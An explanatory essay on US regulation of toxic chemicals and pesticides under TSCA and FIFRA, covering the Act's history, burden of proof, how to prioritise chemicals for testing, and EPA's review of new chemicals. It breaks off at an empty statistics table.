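# Regulating Toxic Chemicals and Pesticides: The Problem of Testing the Riskiest Substances First

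## Why governments began reviewing chemicals before sale

Governments regulate chemicals by deciding which substances companies may make and sell, and on what conditions. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does most of this work under two main statutes. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) governs pesticides. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) governs industrial chemicals, which include solvents, dyes, flame retardants, the ingredients of plastics and most other manufactured chemicals except pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives. When President Gerald Ford signed TSCA, tens of thousands of these chemicals were already in commerce, and he acknowledged in his *Statement on Signing the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) that companies had tested "only a few" for long-term effects. No agency could test them all thoroughly,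 so someone had to decide which to test first. Toxic chemicals are one of the main cases in Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), which asks why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

The hazard of drain cleaner is its capacity to burn skin, which is the same whether the bottle is on a high shelf or open on the kitchen floor beside a toddler. Keeping the bottle on the shelf reduces exposure, which is the amount of the substance that reaches somebody. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that results from hazard and exposure together, so it is low on the shelf and high on the floor. A mildly hazardous chemical in every home may therefore hurt more people than a very hazardous one that stays inside sealed equipment. A regulator needs to know both the hazard and the exposure to judge the risk.

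Exposure also comes in degrees. The dose is the quantity a person takes in, and the response is the effect on the body or, across a group, the share of people who fall ill. Illness was linked to dose among workers at a factory in Hopewell, Virginia, that made the insecticide Kepone in the mid-1970s. In *Epidemic kepone poisoning in chemical workers*, Cannon, Veazey and colleagues (1978) found that 76 of the 133 people who had worked there developed an illness with tremor, nervousness, weight loss, uncontrolled eye movements and low sperm counts. The illness affected 64% of production workers and 16% of other staff. Kepone in the blood averaged 2.53 parts per million in the sick workers and 0.60 in those who stayed well. A wider survey in the records of the CDC, the federal public-health agency, covered workers' families, people employed at nearby businesses and staff at the sewage works that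 received the plant's waste. Kepone was present in every group, but the only people with neurological illness from it had worked at the plant.

That survey asked mainly about neurological symptoms, so it could not show whether the lower doses would cause cancer decades later. Cancer is the harder problem because people manage most everyday dangers by trial and error, stopping when they notice damage. This works only if the damage appears soon, can be traced to its cause, and is still small enough to repair. Cancer tends to meet none of these conditions. The European Environment Agency pointed out in 2001 that the late effects of asbestos and of ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons appeared so long after first exposure that people learned of the hazard too late to prevent irreversible harm. It expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the following fifty years of mesothelioma, a cancer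 caused by inhaling asbestos dust.

EPA's deputy administrator, John Quarles, gave Congress the example of vinyl chloride, a raw material of the plastics industry. According to EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act* (1975), industry was using it extensively when researchers found that it caused a rare form of liver cancer. The rarity was in a way lucky, because doctors notice a few cases of an unusual tumour in one workforce but could easily miss the same number of extra lung cancers among the many that occur anyway.

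Early symptoms can also mislead. The U.S. Senate's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), the conference report on TSCA, notes that some very serious neurological disorders begin with symptoms that seem minor. The members of Congress who negotiated the law's final text therefore required companies to keep records of workers' adverse reactions for thirty years.

### From the 1971 report to the 1976 Act

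The American law began with a study by the Council on Environmental Quality, a body within the Executive Office of the President, which published it as *Toxic Substances* in April 1971. According to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a history in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, the Council found that production of potentially toxic metals and synthetic compounds was widespread and growing fast, and that the evidence pointed to actual or potential danger from many of them. It also found that existing laws could not control these substances and that the government needed new powers to test and regulate them. The Council counted more than 9,000 synthetic organic compounds in commercial use in quantities above 1,000 pounds, with 300 to 500 more added each year.

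The third finding was the most important to the Council's argument, and the one opponents disputed. Dow Chemical later gave Congress a list of 27 existing statutes as proof that the country needed no new one. The Council had already answered this point in its report. Pesticide, drug and food-additive laws allowed control before sale only for a limited range of substances. Air and water laws covered more substances, but they dealt with a pollutant after it had left the factory, and usually after somebody had noticed the problem. The Council wrote that the general population should not "be used as a laboratory."

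In 1968, an outbreak of poisoning from polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) alarmed the public in Japan. In 1973, the country passed a law that created the world's first system for examining new chemicals before they were sold.

According to EPA's own history, *The Toxic Substances Control Act*, the Council's first draft bill would have let EPA require tests of a new chemical before manufacture could begin. After the Commerce Department and the White House budget office raised concerns, President Richard Nixon had that provision removed before the bill went to Congress in February 1971.

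Congress restored advance screening to the proposed law, then argued for five years over how broadly it should apply. In 1972 the Senate voted to make manufacturers submit test results for nearly every new chemical at least 90 days before production. The House wanted this only for substances that EPA had already listed as likely to pose a substantial danger. It passed its bill in the last week of the session, too late to reconcile it with the Senate's. In 1973 both chambers acted early to avoid the same problem, but their negotiators failed to agree for more than a year.

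Meanwhile, more cases of contamination emerged. State health officials forced the Hopewell plant to close in July 1975 after finding the poisoned workers. Governor Mills Godwin later closed the James River to fishing from Richmond to the Chesapeake Bay, calling it a precautionary measure (Library of Virginia, 2025). The CBS programme *60 Minutes* brought the story to a national audience. In Michigan, polybrominated biphenyls (PBBs), a family of flame retardants, had contaminated farm products. PCBs, long-lived industrial liquids related to PBBs, had polluted the Hudson and other rivers.

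Of these cases, PCBs were the strongest argument for a new statute. *The Proposed Toxic Substances Control Act*, a commentary from the period of debate, points out that the air and water laws gave no power to stop anyone from making PCBs, and that in some instances environmental health disasters had to happen before anyone could identify a toxic substance. Kepone was a weaker example because it was an insecticide, and TSCA leaves pesticides to FIFRA. The law that the Hopewell case helped to pass would therefore not have covered Kepone made for sale as a pesticide.

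The White House had to be persuaded that chemicals should be reviewed before sale. A staff paper of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, argued for waiting. It claimed that regulators knew of no substance they wanted to ban but could not ban under existing law. Eleven months later Ford's aide Jim Cannon sent him a file on the finished bill, *S. 3149* (1976), in which the budget office conceded that there was no effective way to regulate PCBs unless they got into the water supply. Waiting had been reasonable only while regulators knew of no such gap in the law, and it is a poor policy anyway for harms that take twenty years to appear.

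The compromise that broke the deadlock gave EPA notice of every new chemical, as the Senate had wanted, but exempted mixtures. The last dispute was over what EPA could do after receiving a notice. The Senate wanted to let the agency keep a chemical off the market on its own authority, while the House insisted on a court injunction. Under the final text, EPA could propose an order, but if the manufacturer objected, the order did not take effect and EPA had to go to court. Congress also wrote a phase-out of PCBs into the Act.

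The main trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, supported the resulting bill, though Dow did not. According to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, manufacturers doubted that they would get a more lenient bill because a Democratic victory in the coming election looked likely. The Senate passed the bill by 73 to 6 and the House by 360 to 35. Ford signed it on October 11, 1976, hours before it would have lapsed.

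### Three aims in one law

The U.S. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) opens with three statements of policy. Companies that make or process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data on the chemicals' effects. The government should have adequate authority over chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", and over imminent hazards. The government should use that authority in a way that does not "impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation".

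The third aim addressed the industry's main complaint. According to the budget office's summary for Ford, companies argued that making it harder to bring products to market would reduce innovation, raise prices, give consumers less variety, and cause American exporters to lose ground to foreign rivals. Congress still put protection against unreasonable risk first, calling it the law's "primary purpose" in the same sentence. The clause on innovation remains in the current US Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Findings, policy, and intent*.

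The Act's list of definitions omits the key word "unreasonable". EPA has understood it to require comparing a substance's risks with the benefits of using it. A chemical can therefore be dangerous and still lawful if its uses are valuable enough, and two honest officials with the same toxicity data can reach different conclusions.

### A licence for pesticides, a notice for everything else

The two statutes work differently. A pesticide needs a licence, called a registration, before anyone may sell it, and the applicant supplies the safety data. Drugs are licensed in a similar way. Under the 1976 Act, the manufacturer of an industrial chemical only had to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production, and could go ahead when the period ended unless EPA had stepped in. EPA could extend the period for good cause by up to 90 days.

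The laws differed more in the evidence they required than in their procedures. In a TSCA notice, a manufacturer had to include the health and environmental test data it already possessed or controlled, and describe other data it knew of or could reasonably find. It usually did not have to run new tests. *The Toxic Substances Control Act* calls TSCA a "weaker notification statute" compared with the drug law, and notes that EPA often had to judge a new chemical within 90 days with little or no health data.

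There is a case for testing pesticides more heavily than industrial chemicals. Pesticides are designed to be poisonous and farmers spread them on food crops, so regulators know from the start that they are hazardous and that people will be exposed to them. Many industrial chemicals are neither very toxic nor widely encountered. Fully testing several hundred new compounds a year would have cost a great deal, and most would have proved harmless. This supports lighter testing for most industrial chemicals, but it is a much weaker argument for a rule under which the agency gets only the data the manufacturer already has.

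The Act also distinguished between new and existing chemicals. EPA had to compile an inventory of the substances that companies were already making, importing or processing in the United States, and any chemical missing from it counted as "new". *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* (Wilson and Schwarzman, 2009) reports that about 62,000 substances were in commerce when the law passed. All of them could stay on sale without review. The Act therefore applied closer scrutiny based on a chemical's date of introduction rather than its danger, and the chemicals it scrutinized more closely were a small share of production. More than thirty years later, those introduced since 1976 made up less than 1% of production by volume, according to the same paper.

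### Who has to supply the evidence

In chemical regulation, the burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence needed for a decision, and it can fall on either the producer or the regulator. Who bears it matters most when data are missing, because the side with the burden then loses by default. It matters less when good data exist, since both sides can read the same studies.

If the law requires producers to show that their chemicals are safe, a solvent that nobody has tested for cancer stays off the market until somebody does the study. If the regulator has to prove harm instead, the solvent can go on sale or stay there, because the regulator lacks the evidence to restrict it. Both rules lead to mistakes. The first delays harmless products and costs their makers money, which hurts small firms most, while the second leaves people exposed to harmful products. The first kind of mistake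 is easier to see, since a company knows which product the government has held up, but a worker with cancer may never learn which chemical caused it.

Congress's first stated aim in TSCA was that producers should develop the data, but the Act required EPA to have evidence about a chemical before it could make a company test it. EPA had to issue a formal regulation, and to do that it had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The producers then paid for the tests, and competitors who relied on the results had to share the cost.

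Wilson and Schwarzman call this a "logical paralysis". Denison, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calls it a classic Catch-22 and contrasts it with the rules for pesticides and drugs, whose makers must demonstrate safety. The second route offered a partial way out, because it required EPA to show only large volumes and wide exposure, not signs of toxicity. But EPA often lacked exposure data too. EPA's *Train Sees New Toxic Substances Law as "Preventive Medicine"* (1976) quotes Russell Train, who ran the agency when the Act passed, as saying that "we know so little—so abysmally little" about these chemicals, including how many people came into contact with them and how many new compounds companies sold each year. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, still described obtaining data as a heavy burden on EPA.

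Wilson and Schwarzman argue that TSCA's reporting duty also discouraged companies from investigating their own products. A manufacturer that obtains information pointing to a substantial risk must report it to EPA, but one that runs no tests has nothing to report. Under a licensing system, the same company would have had to run the tests before selling anything.

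## How to choose which substances to test first

Whether producers or taxpayers pay for toxicity tests, someone has to decide which chemicals to test first. *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals* (Judson, Richard and colleagues, 2008), an EPA survey of the available data, reports that a full set of animal studies for a single chemical can cost millions of dollars and take two or three years. For decades, American regulators had no deliberate order for testing and mostly dealt with chemicals that had already caused harm.

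### From waiting for damage to setting priorities

Morone and Woodhouse started their research believing that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies. They finished it with a better opinion of the regulators, partly because of the history of pesticides. Soon after American growers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed they were losing bees. Entomologists netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so.

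Residues on fruit took longer to fix. Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears in 1919, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world trade, but exporters did not limit arsenic until Britain threatened an embargo in the mid-1920s. The long-run trend was still good. In 1970, residues of DDT and other long-lasting pesticides in food came close to the official limit. By the 1980s, Americans' expected daily intake of malathion, a newer insecticide, was less than 1% of its limit.

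Morone and Woodhouse did not think learning from damage would work for chemicals in general. Pesticides contained only about 600 chemicals, few enough for people to watch each one for signs of harm, but companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals in all. Even with pesticides, the harm had been substantial and perhaps partly irreversible.

In 1938 Congress required drug companies to test their products before selling them, and in 1947 it extended advance testing to pesticides. In 1958 it banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, even if the effect was weak. Morone and Woodhouse considered this ban too strict to work, because chemists with better instruments can find traces of a suspect substance in almost any food.

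The 1976 Act set up the Interagency Testing Committee, a group of federal officials, to recommend which industrial chemicals already in use should be tested. Its priority list is limited to fifty entries at a time. By 1986 the committee had considered nearly 4,000 chemicals, reviewed about 500 in detail and recommended more than 100 chemicals or classes of chemicals. Its members worked part-time, with a budget of about $400,000 a year. Morone and Woodhouse called the effort "a genuine breakthrough in government's approach to regulation", but thought it was too early to say whether the results would be significant.

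Their favourable verdict depends on what counts as a catastrophe. They were concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and concluded that synthetic chemicals had not done so. But they cited estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10% of cancer deaths. More than 400,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year in the mid-1980s, so even the low estimate means over 16,000 deaths a year. They did not blame synthetic chemicals because asbestos, mining, welding and similar hazards accounted for much of this. They also admitted that cancers from recent exposures had yet to appear, and industry had made about ten times as many synthetic chemicals between 1965 and 1985 as in all earlier history.

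The book's closing advice includes two strategies that lead to different priorities. The first is to attack the risks that are clearly worse than others. Morone and Woodhouse reproduce estimates that highway safety programmes saved a life for about $140,000, while limits on benzene in workplaces cost $300 million per life saved. With a gap that large, nobody needs precise figures to decide where to spend the next dollar. The second strategy is to direct research at the uncertainties that matter most to a decision. A regulator can follow both, but the worst risk is often not the one most in need of research.

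### What a test is worth

The value of a test is the chance that its result changes a decision, times the harm avoided if it does, minus the cost of the test. If the regulator would do nothing regardless of the result, that chance is zero and the money is wasted. The result is also unlikely to change a decision when everyone already knows that the substance is dangerous.

The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, similarly defines the value of information as the reduction in the expected cost of misclassifying a chemical. In its example, cigarette smoke was causing about 130,000 cancer deaths a year, compared with perhaps 10 from vinyl chloride, but more tests would hardly have changed anyone's opinion of smoke. *Toxicity Testing* gives higher priority to a chemical that resembles vinyl chloride in structure and use,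 has damaged genes in laboratory cultures, and has not yet been tested in rodents. It concedes that a rigorous calculation might be impossible in practice, since very different harms would have to be put on one scale.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a harmful chemical does $100 million of damage if it stays on sale, that restricting any chemical costs $25 million in lost benefits, and that the test is never wrong. Catching a harmful chemical that would have stayed on sale then saves $75 million, while clearing a harmless one that the regulator would have restricted saves $25 million.

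| Chance that the chemical is harmful | Best decision without a test | Chance that the test changes it | Saving if it does | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave on sale | 2% | $75 million | $1.5 million |
| 20% | Leave on sale | 20% | $75 million | $15 million |
| 95% | Restrict | 5% | $25 million | $1.25 million |

If the test costs $5 million, only the chemical in the middle row is worth testing. The one in the bottom row is the riskiest, and the regulator should restrict it without testing it. The expected saving from testing is greatest when the chance of harm is 25%, because the expected damage then equals the cost of a restriction and, without a test, neither choice is better.

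Tests also take time, and people remain exposed until the results arrive. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) puts a monetary value on that delay. It compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical that could kill people. One takes a year and costs $5,000, while the other takes five years and costs $5 million but estimates toxicity much more precisely.

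When little was known about the chemical's toxicity and the regulator weighed costs against benefits, the quick test lowered the total expected cost to society by about $7 billion, while the slow test raised it by about $2.3 billion. The slow test did worse than no test because the existing evidence already justified cutting exposure by 73%, but in the model the regulator made no cut until the results came in. The researchers also modelled a regulator who may act only when almost sure that the risk is above a fixed limit. Both tests were then worth more than $20 billion, because this regulator would have done nothing without them.

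The dollar figures come from invented inputs, so readers can learn little from them about any real chemical. But the comparison supports a sequence that Morone and Woodhouse recommend, in which regulators take precautions first, test while the precautions are in force, and then tighten or relax them according to the results. With precautions already in place, a regulator loses much less by waiting for a good study.

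### Fifty tests for a thousand chemicals

Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals and can test only 50. It has flagged 100 of them as suspicious, and 20% of these are harmful, compared with 2% of the other 900. That makes 20 harmful chemicals in the flagged group and 18 in the rest, or 38 altogether.

If the agency spends all fifty tests on flagged chemicals, it should find 10 harmful ones. If it picks fifty at random from the whole thousand, it should find 1.9. Testing flagged chemicals therefore finds about five times as many harmful ones, even though four out of five flagged chemicals are harmless.

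But the agency could test every flagged chemical and still miss 18 of the 38 harmful ones. Only 2% of the unflagged chemicals are harmful, compared with 20% of the flagged ones, but the unflagged group is so much larger that it contains almost as many harmful chemicals. A good ranking helps the agency decide what to test first, but a low rank does not mean a chemical is safe.

The benefit of testing also depends on whether regulators act on the results. With the figures used above, fifty tests at $5 million each cost $250 million and find 10 harmful chemicals. Restricting all 10 would save $750 million. If only one is restricted, the savings fall to $75 million, less than a third of what the tests cost. The real benefit could be larger, because some buyers may drop a chemical after reading a bad result. Even so, an agency that restricts one in ten of the harmful chemicals it finds would gain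 more by acting on the other nine than by improving its ranking.

### Ranking chemicals with little data

Regulators usually begin with production volume, which is one of the easier figures to obtain. Larger volumes make exposure more likely, but volume is only a rough guide. A factory may make millions of pounds of a chemical and convert all of it into other substances inside closed equipment, while people swallow most of a food colouring made in small batches. The National Academies' *Detailed Description of the Operation of an Illustrative System*, a chapter of the 1984 study, therefore combines volume with use. In its scheme, a food chemical or drug with production above 10,000 pounds a year has the same 20% chance of high exposure as a general industrial chemical with production above 100 million pounds a year.

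Direct measurements of exposure would be better, but they are scarce. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the only nearly comprehensive source in the mid-1980s was a 1972 survey of 5,000 workplaces. Because many degreasing solvents contain chlorobenzene, the survey's compilers counted every employee of a workplace that used degreasing solvents as exposed to chlorobenzene. EPA later concluded that this had exaggerated exposure by up to 1,000%.

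Chemists can also compare a molecule's structure with those of known poisons. The 1984 chapter linked about 80 structural groups to particular health effects, but warned that structure helped only slightly in predicting harm.

Persistent chemicals, which break down slowly, also deserve early testing because mistakes with them are hard to undo. They can build up with each use and remain after people stop using them. By the 1920s, some orchard soils held 600 parts per million of arsenic from old sprays, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive.

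None of these signals is good enough to decide how a chemical should be regulated, so regulators tend to use them in stages, an approach known as tiered testing. The 1984 scheme starts with a computer search of about 70,000 chemicals, based only on volume, use, structure and toxicity results already on file. Assessors then compile dossiers, usually one to ten pages long, and record how worried they are about each chemical and how confident they are in that judgment. Expensive laboratory studies come last, for the few chemicals that still seem to need them.

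The drawback, according to the National Research Council study, is that the crudest information is used for the most sorting. A chemical that reaches people by an unusual route may be eliminated at the start, before anyone has looked at it closely. The Interagency Testing Committee reduces this danger by allowing chemicals it has eliminated to be reconsidered.

Reviewing a chemical again helps little if nobody has learned anything new about it. Ranking chemicals requires some of the data that testing is meant to supply, and this would be true even if the law let EPA order any test. Morone and Woodhouse quote a group of risk assessors as saying that "the information needed to establish priorities is not available" and that collecting it might overwhelm the system.

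The 1984 chapter starts from a guess that 1% of all chemicals are potent carcinogens. It puts the chance at about 12% for a chemical that the main federal registry of toxic effects listed as damaging genes or causing tumours that were not necessarily malignant, and at 0.3% for a chemical missing from the registry. The registry mostly recorded positive results, so an untested chemical would generally be missing from it and would score as safer than average.

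This makes some sense if earlier researchers chose the most suspicious chemicals to study, but much less if they chose chemicals that were famous or easy to work with. The paper calls its estimates highly speculative, but even by those estimates, the unlisted chemicals would include about 160 of the 700 potent carcinogens.

The problem continued after the 1980s. Judson and colleagues examined 9,912 chemicals and found at least a limited toxicity summary for about two-thirds of them and a carefully checked evaluation for about a quarter. They had selected chemicals that were widely used, likely to reach people or already well studied, so the gaps are probably worse among the tens of thousands they left out. They noted that there were too many chemicals even to put them all through a programme for setting priorities.

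An agency that tests only the chemicals it already suspects can't discover that it suspects the wrong ones. It can partly solve this problem by testing a few unflagged chemicals at random. In the example of 1,000 chemicals, moving ten of the fifty tests to the unflagged group would, on average, lose about two findings of harm and gain 0.2. That loss seems worthwhile because the random tests would help the agency learn whether its flags identify the riskier chemicals. If 2% of unflagged chemicals are harmful, ten tests have an 18% chance of finding at least one. If 20% are harmful, the chance is 89%.

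### The case for basic data on everything

The rival policy is to require a minimum set of data on every chemical, whether or not it is suspected of being harmful. The National Research Council study found that 78% of the chemicals in highest-volume commercial use lacked even minimal toxicity testing. Thirteen years later, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* reported no significant improvement and criticized Congress for promising to have the risks identified but instead leaving the public as guinea pigs.

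A minimum set of data on every chemical would give the agency a chance of catching the 18 harmful ones that its flags missed. Manufacturers could also compare two solvents before choosing one, which is impossible if only one has been tested. And companies would no longer gain by leaving their products untested.

The cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If a basic set of tests costs $100,000 per chemical, testing all 1,000 chemicals would take $100 million of the $250 million budget, leaving enough for thirty full studies instead of fifty. To match the original plan, those thirty would have to find 10 harmful chemicals, so the basic data would need to raise the share of harmful chemicals among those fully studied from 20% to about 33%. That would be easy with good basic tests but hard with poor ones. If producers pay for the basic tests, the agency can still run all fifty full studies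 and doesn't need a higher share to match the original plan, though society still bears the expense.

The case for a minimum set of tests depends heavily on which tests it includes. The standard test for cancer is the lifetime rodent bioassay, in which researchers dose rats or mice for most of their lives and count the tumours. Lave, Ennever and Rosenkranz (1988), in *Information value of the rodent bioassay*, compared it with no testing and found that it was not cost-effective for most chemicals. This is a strong argument against requiring a bioassay for every chemical, but not against cheaper tests that would show which chemicals need one. Under the 1984 scheme, a large class of chemicals that seemed to combine low exposure with low toxicity would get even less testing, with only an inexpensive check on exposure and no toxicity tests.

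That scheme and the minimum-data policy both screen every chemical inexpensively before examining a few at greater expense. They differ over whether the screening should use existing data or require new data. New data seem the better choice for widely used chemicals, because a lack of data is poor evidence of safety. But new data would not help an agency that cannot act on them. An agency that restricts one in ten of the harmful chemicals it identifies would restrict only about four, even if basic tests led it to all 38.

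## How a new industrial chemical is reviewed before manufacture

A regulator can stop a chemical most easily before anyone makes it, when no factory depends on it and no worker has breathed it in. In the United States, regulators get this chance when a company files a premanufacture notice, the 90-day notice for new industrial chemicals under TSCA. Suppose a company has invented a solvent for cleaning metal parts and has never tested it on animals.

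### From the notice to a decision

According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the notice must identify the solvent and describe how the company will make it, how much it expects to produce, how customers will use it, how people might be exposed and where the waste will go. The company has no test data to attach, so it leaves that part of the form almost empty.

EPA's *New Chemicals Program Meetings and Review Process* sets out the timetable that staff followed before Congress changed the law in 2016. Between days 8 and 12, they would check that the solvent was new, look for by-products and impurities from manufacturing, and consider the solvent's physical properties. Vapour pressure indicates how readily the solvent will evaporate from an open tank into the air that workers breathe. The octanol–water partition coefficient compares how well it dissolves in a fatty alcohol and in water,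 and a high value means it may build up in body fat.

Between days 9 and 13, a team of chemists, biologists, toxicologists and information specialists predicts what the solvent will do to people and wildlife. With no test results, they rely on structure–activity prediction. They look for already tested chemicals with similar molecules and judge whether the differences matter. They also use equations fitted to past test results. One equation might predict toxicity to fish from the partition coefficient, since within a family of similar chemicals the more fat-soluble ones tend to be more toxic.

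Other staff estimate exposure between days 10 and 19, covering workers, consumers and releases to the environment. Nobody has used the solvent yet, so the staff depend heavily on the company's forecasts. Assessors can then compare the hazard and exposure estimates. If rats showed no ill effects from a similar solvent at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and a worker is likely to take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, the margin is 200. Assessors commonly want at least 100, which allows a factor of ten for people being more sensitive than rats and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others.

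Between days 15 and 20, representatives of each discipline hold EPA's Focus meeting. Under the old system, they could drop the solvent from further review, restrict it, or ban it until the company supplied test results. They sent harder cases to a fuller review that lasted until about day 85. EPA's *PMN Review Process* page, updated in June 2026, still lists these meetings and describes a 90-day process.

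If EPA has concerns, it usually negotiates a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions such as protective equipment, limits on releases or a deadline for tests. A consent order binds only the company that signs it, so to cover others EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which requires any company to send a new notice before using the chemical in a way the rule lists. EPA can also prohibit the chemical, but the company often withdraws its notice before that happens.

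A company that gets clearance must send EPA a notice of commencement within 30 days of starting production. J. J. Keller's *After PMN or MCAN submission* explains that the substance counts as part of the Inventory once EPA receives that notice. The solvent is then an existing chemical, and unless EPA has issued a significant new use rule, other companies can make it in any quantity and sell it for other uses.

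The review's reliance on forecasts that can soon be out of date is a serious weakness. GAO found that production and uses could change substantially after a review, and that EPA wrote significant new use rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals. If somebody put the solvent in a spray and exposure rose to four times the forecast, the margin would fall from 200 to 50, and the company would not have to tell EPA.

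### Chemicals that skip the full review

The 1976 Act exempts small quantities made solely for research, provided the company warns the people handling them of any health risk it has reason to suspect. The company does not need to apply for this exemption. Chemists make many compounds that never leave the laboratory, and a 90-day wait for each would stop much work while protecting few people.

A company that wants to test the market for a new chemical with a limited number of customers can apply for a test-marketing exemption. It must show that the trial will not present an unreasonable risk, and EPA has 45 days to decide. Companies rarely use this exemption. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* records 18 applications between June 2016 and the start of August 2025, compared with 2,436 premanufacture notices.

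Companies applied far more often for the low-volume exemption, about 2,650 times in the same period. It covers production of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, has a 30-day review, and applies only to the company that requested it. Across all types of exemption, EPA granted about 79% of the applications it finished reviewing.

A limit on annual volume offers less protection against persistent chemicals because they build up from year to year. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substance Control Act* (2024) partly addressed this. The rule bars the low-volume exemption for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly, and for certain other persistent, toxic chemicals that build up in living things. It also requires companies to wait for EPA's approval before starting production.

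Many polymers need no advance notice if they meet EPA's criteria. The reasoning is that very large molecules pass poorly through the skin or gut. The company must keep records showing that its polymer qualifies.

### Why companies file without data

The company with the solvent could have tested it before filing. According to Black (2005), in *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*, Charles Auer, who ran EPA's toxics office, said the information EPA wanted cost around $250,000 per new chemical. A good result might help the solvent through the review, but with a bad one the company would have paid for evidence that EPA could use to restrict its product. Denison (2010), in *EPA IG report*, sums up this disincentive as "No data, no problem". Wilson and Schwarzman found the same disincentive in TSCA's reporting duty.

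Counts of the data in companies' notices fit this account. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that more than half of the notices for chemicals with consumer uses reported no toxicity data, even though these notices contained such data more often than others did. An EPA evaluation cited by Wilson and Schwarzman in 2009 found that 85% of notices lacked data on health effects and 67% had no health or environmental data of any kind. The 85% figure dates from 2005 or earlier, since an attorney at Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) quoted it to Black that year.

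Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini (2010) report in *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay* that EPA had received about 50,000 notices since 1979, and that 4,997 of them, or 10%, included data on whether the chemical causes mutations, which can lead to cancer. Most of those data came from the Salmonella assay, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count how many mutate.

Auer defended the system by arguing that requiring tests in advance would make companies pay for them before knowing whether anyone wanted to buy the chemical, which could discourage them from developing better ones. By GAO's count, EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 new-chemical submissions by 2005, but companies had made only about 20,000 of the substances. At $250,000 each, testing them all in advance would have cost about $10 billion, half of it on chemicals that nobody made. This is a good reason to delay expensive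 tests until a chemical starts to sell, but a poor reason to omit the Salmonella assay, which Claxton and colleagues describe as inexpensive.

A comparison of two studies suggests that cheap early tests can change which products companies choose to develop. In one study of 100 randomly chosen commercial chemicals, 22% caused mutations in the Salmonella assay. Among 525 marketed drugs in the other, the figure for bacterial tests was about 7%, which the paper attributes to drug companies dropping mutagenic molecules early in development. The comparison is rough because the drug study left out several groups, including cancer drugs, and the chemical study was small.

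Industry representatives objected to the claim that companies got new chemicals through review without any evidence. In *Obstructing Authority* (Phillips 2006), Kathleen Roberts of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, says that if EPA finds no chemical similar enough for comparison, it tells the company to run a test. The company then runs the test or withdraws its notice. This safeguard works only when EPA staff realize that their comparison is weak.

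### How far to trust the predictions

GAO reported that EPA's models did not always predict physical and chemical properties accurately, and that predicting general health effects depended on finding a suitable related chemical that had already been tested. David Bennett, the lead analyst, told Black that in some cases there were few data on how accurate the models were. Karen Florini, the Environmental Defense attorney, said that reliable models did not exist for many long-term effects other than cancer.

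EPA replied that the models were screening tools, meant to pick out chemicals for closer study. Citing limited validation studies, it said the models were more likely to flag a chemical of low concern (a false positive) than to pass one of higher concern (a false negative).

When most new chemicals are harmless, a model can produce more false positives than false negatives and still miss a large share of the harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new chemicals are harmful, and a model flags 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It has made 90 false positives and only 40 false negatives, but it has missed 40% of the harmful chemicals.

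False alarms are also easier to discover than missed hazards. If EPA flags a chemical and the company tests it, a good result shows that the flag was a mistake. A hazardous chemical that the model passes may never be tested, so nobody learns of the error. Random tests of the chemicals that passed would also help find these errors.

Outsiders could do little to check the predictions, because a toxicologist can't evaluate a comparison between two molecules without knowing what both of them are. EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. Wilson and Schwarzman cite an assessment in which 90% of the confidentiality claims in notices concealed the chemical's identity.

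EPA reportedly took some form of action on fewer than 10% of the 36,600 new chemicals that companies proposed between 1979 and 2004. The rest may have been safe as proposed, but EPA had so few test results that it had no good way to show this.

### From silence to a required finding

Before 2016, a company could start production if EPA did not respond. EPA says it made a formal determination on only about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from review, allowing them onto the market. Since the amendments of June 22, 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every notice before the chemical can go on sale.

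To clear a chemical without an order, EPA must find that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". Otherwise EPA finds that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that companies will make it in large quantities and exposure will be substantial, or that there is too little information to judge. Any of these findings leads to restrictions or a ban.

Before the reform, a company could benefit from filing without test data and from a slow review. Now a slow review keeps the product off the market, and insufficient information is itself a ground for an order. But companies still don't have to run a standard set of tests before filing, and a company that leaves its solvent untested loses nothing if EPA's models predict that the solvent is safe.

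EPA's statistics on how the new system has worked cover all notices, including those for new microbes and significant new uses of chemicals.

| Outcome | June 2016 to July 2025 | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
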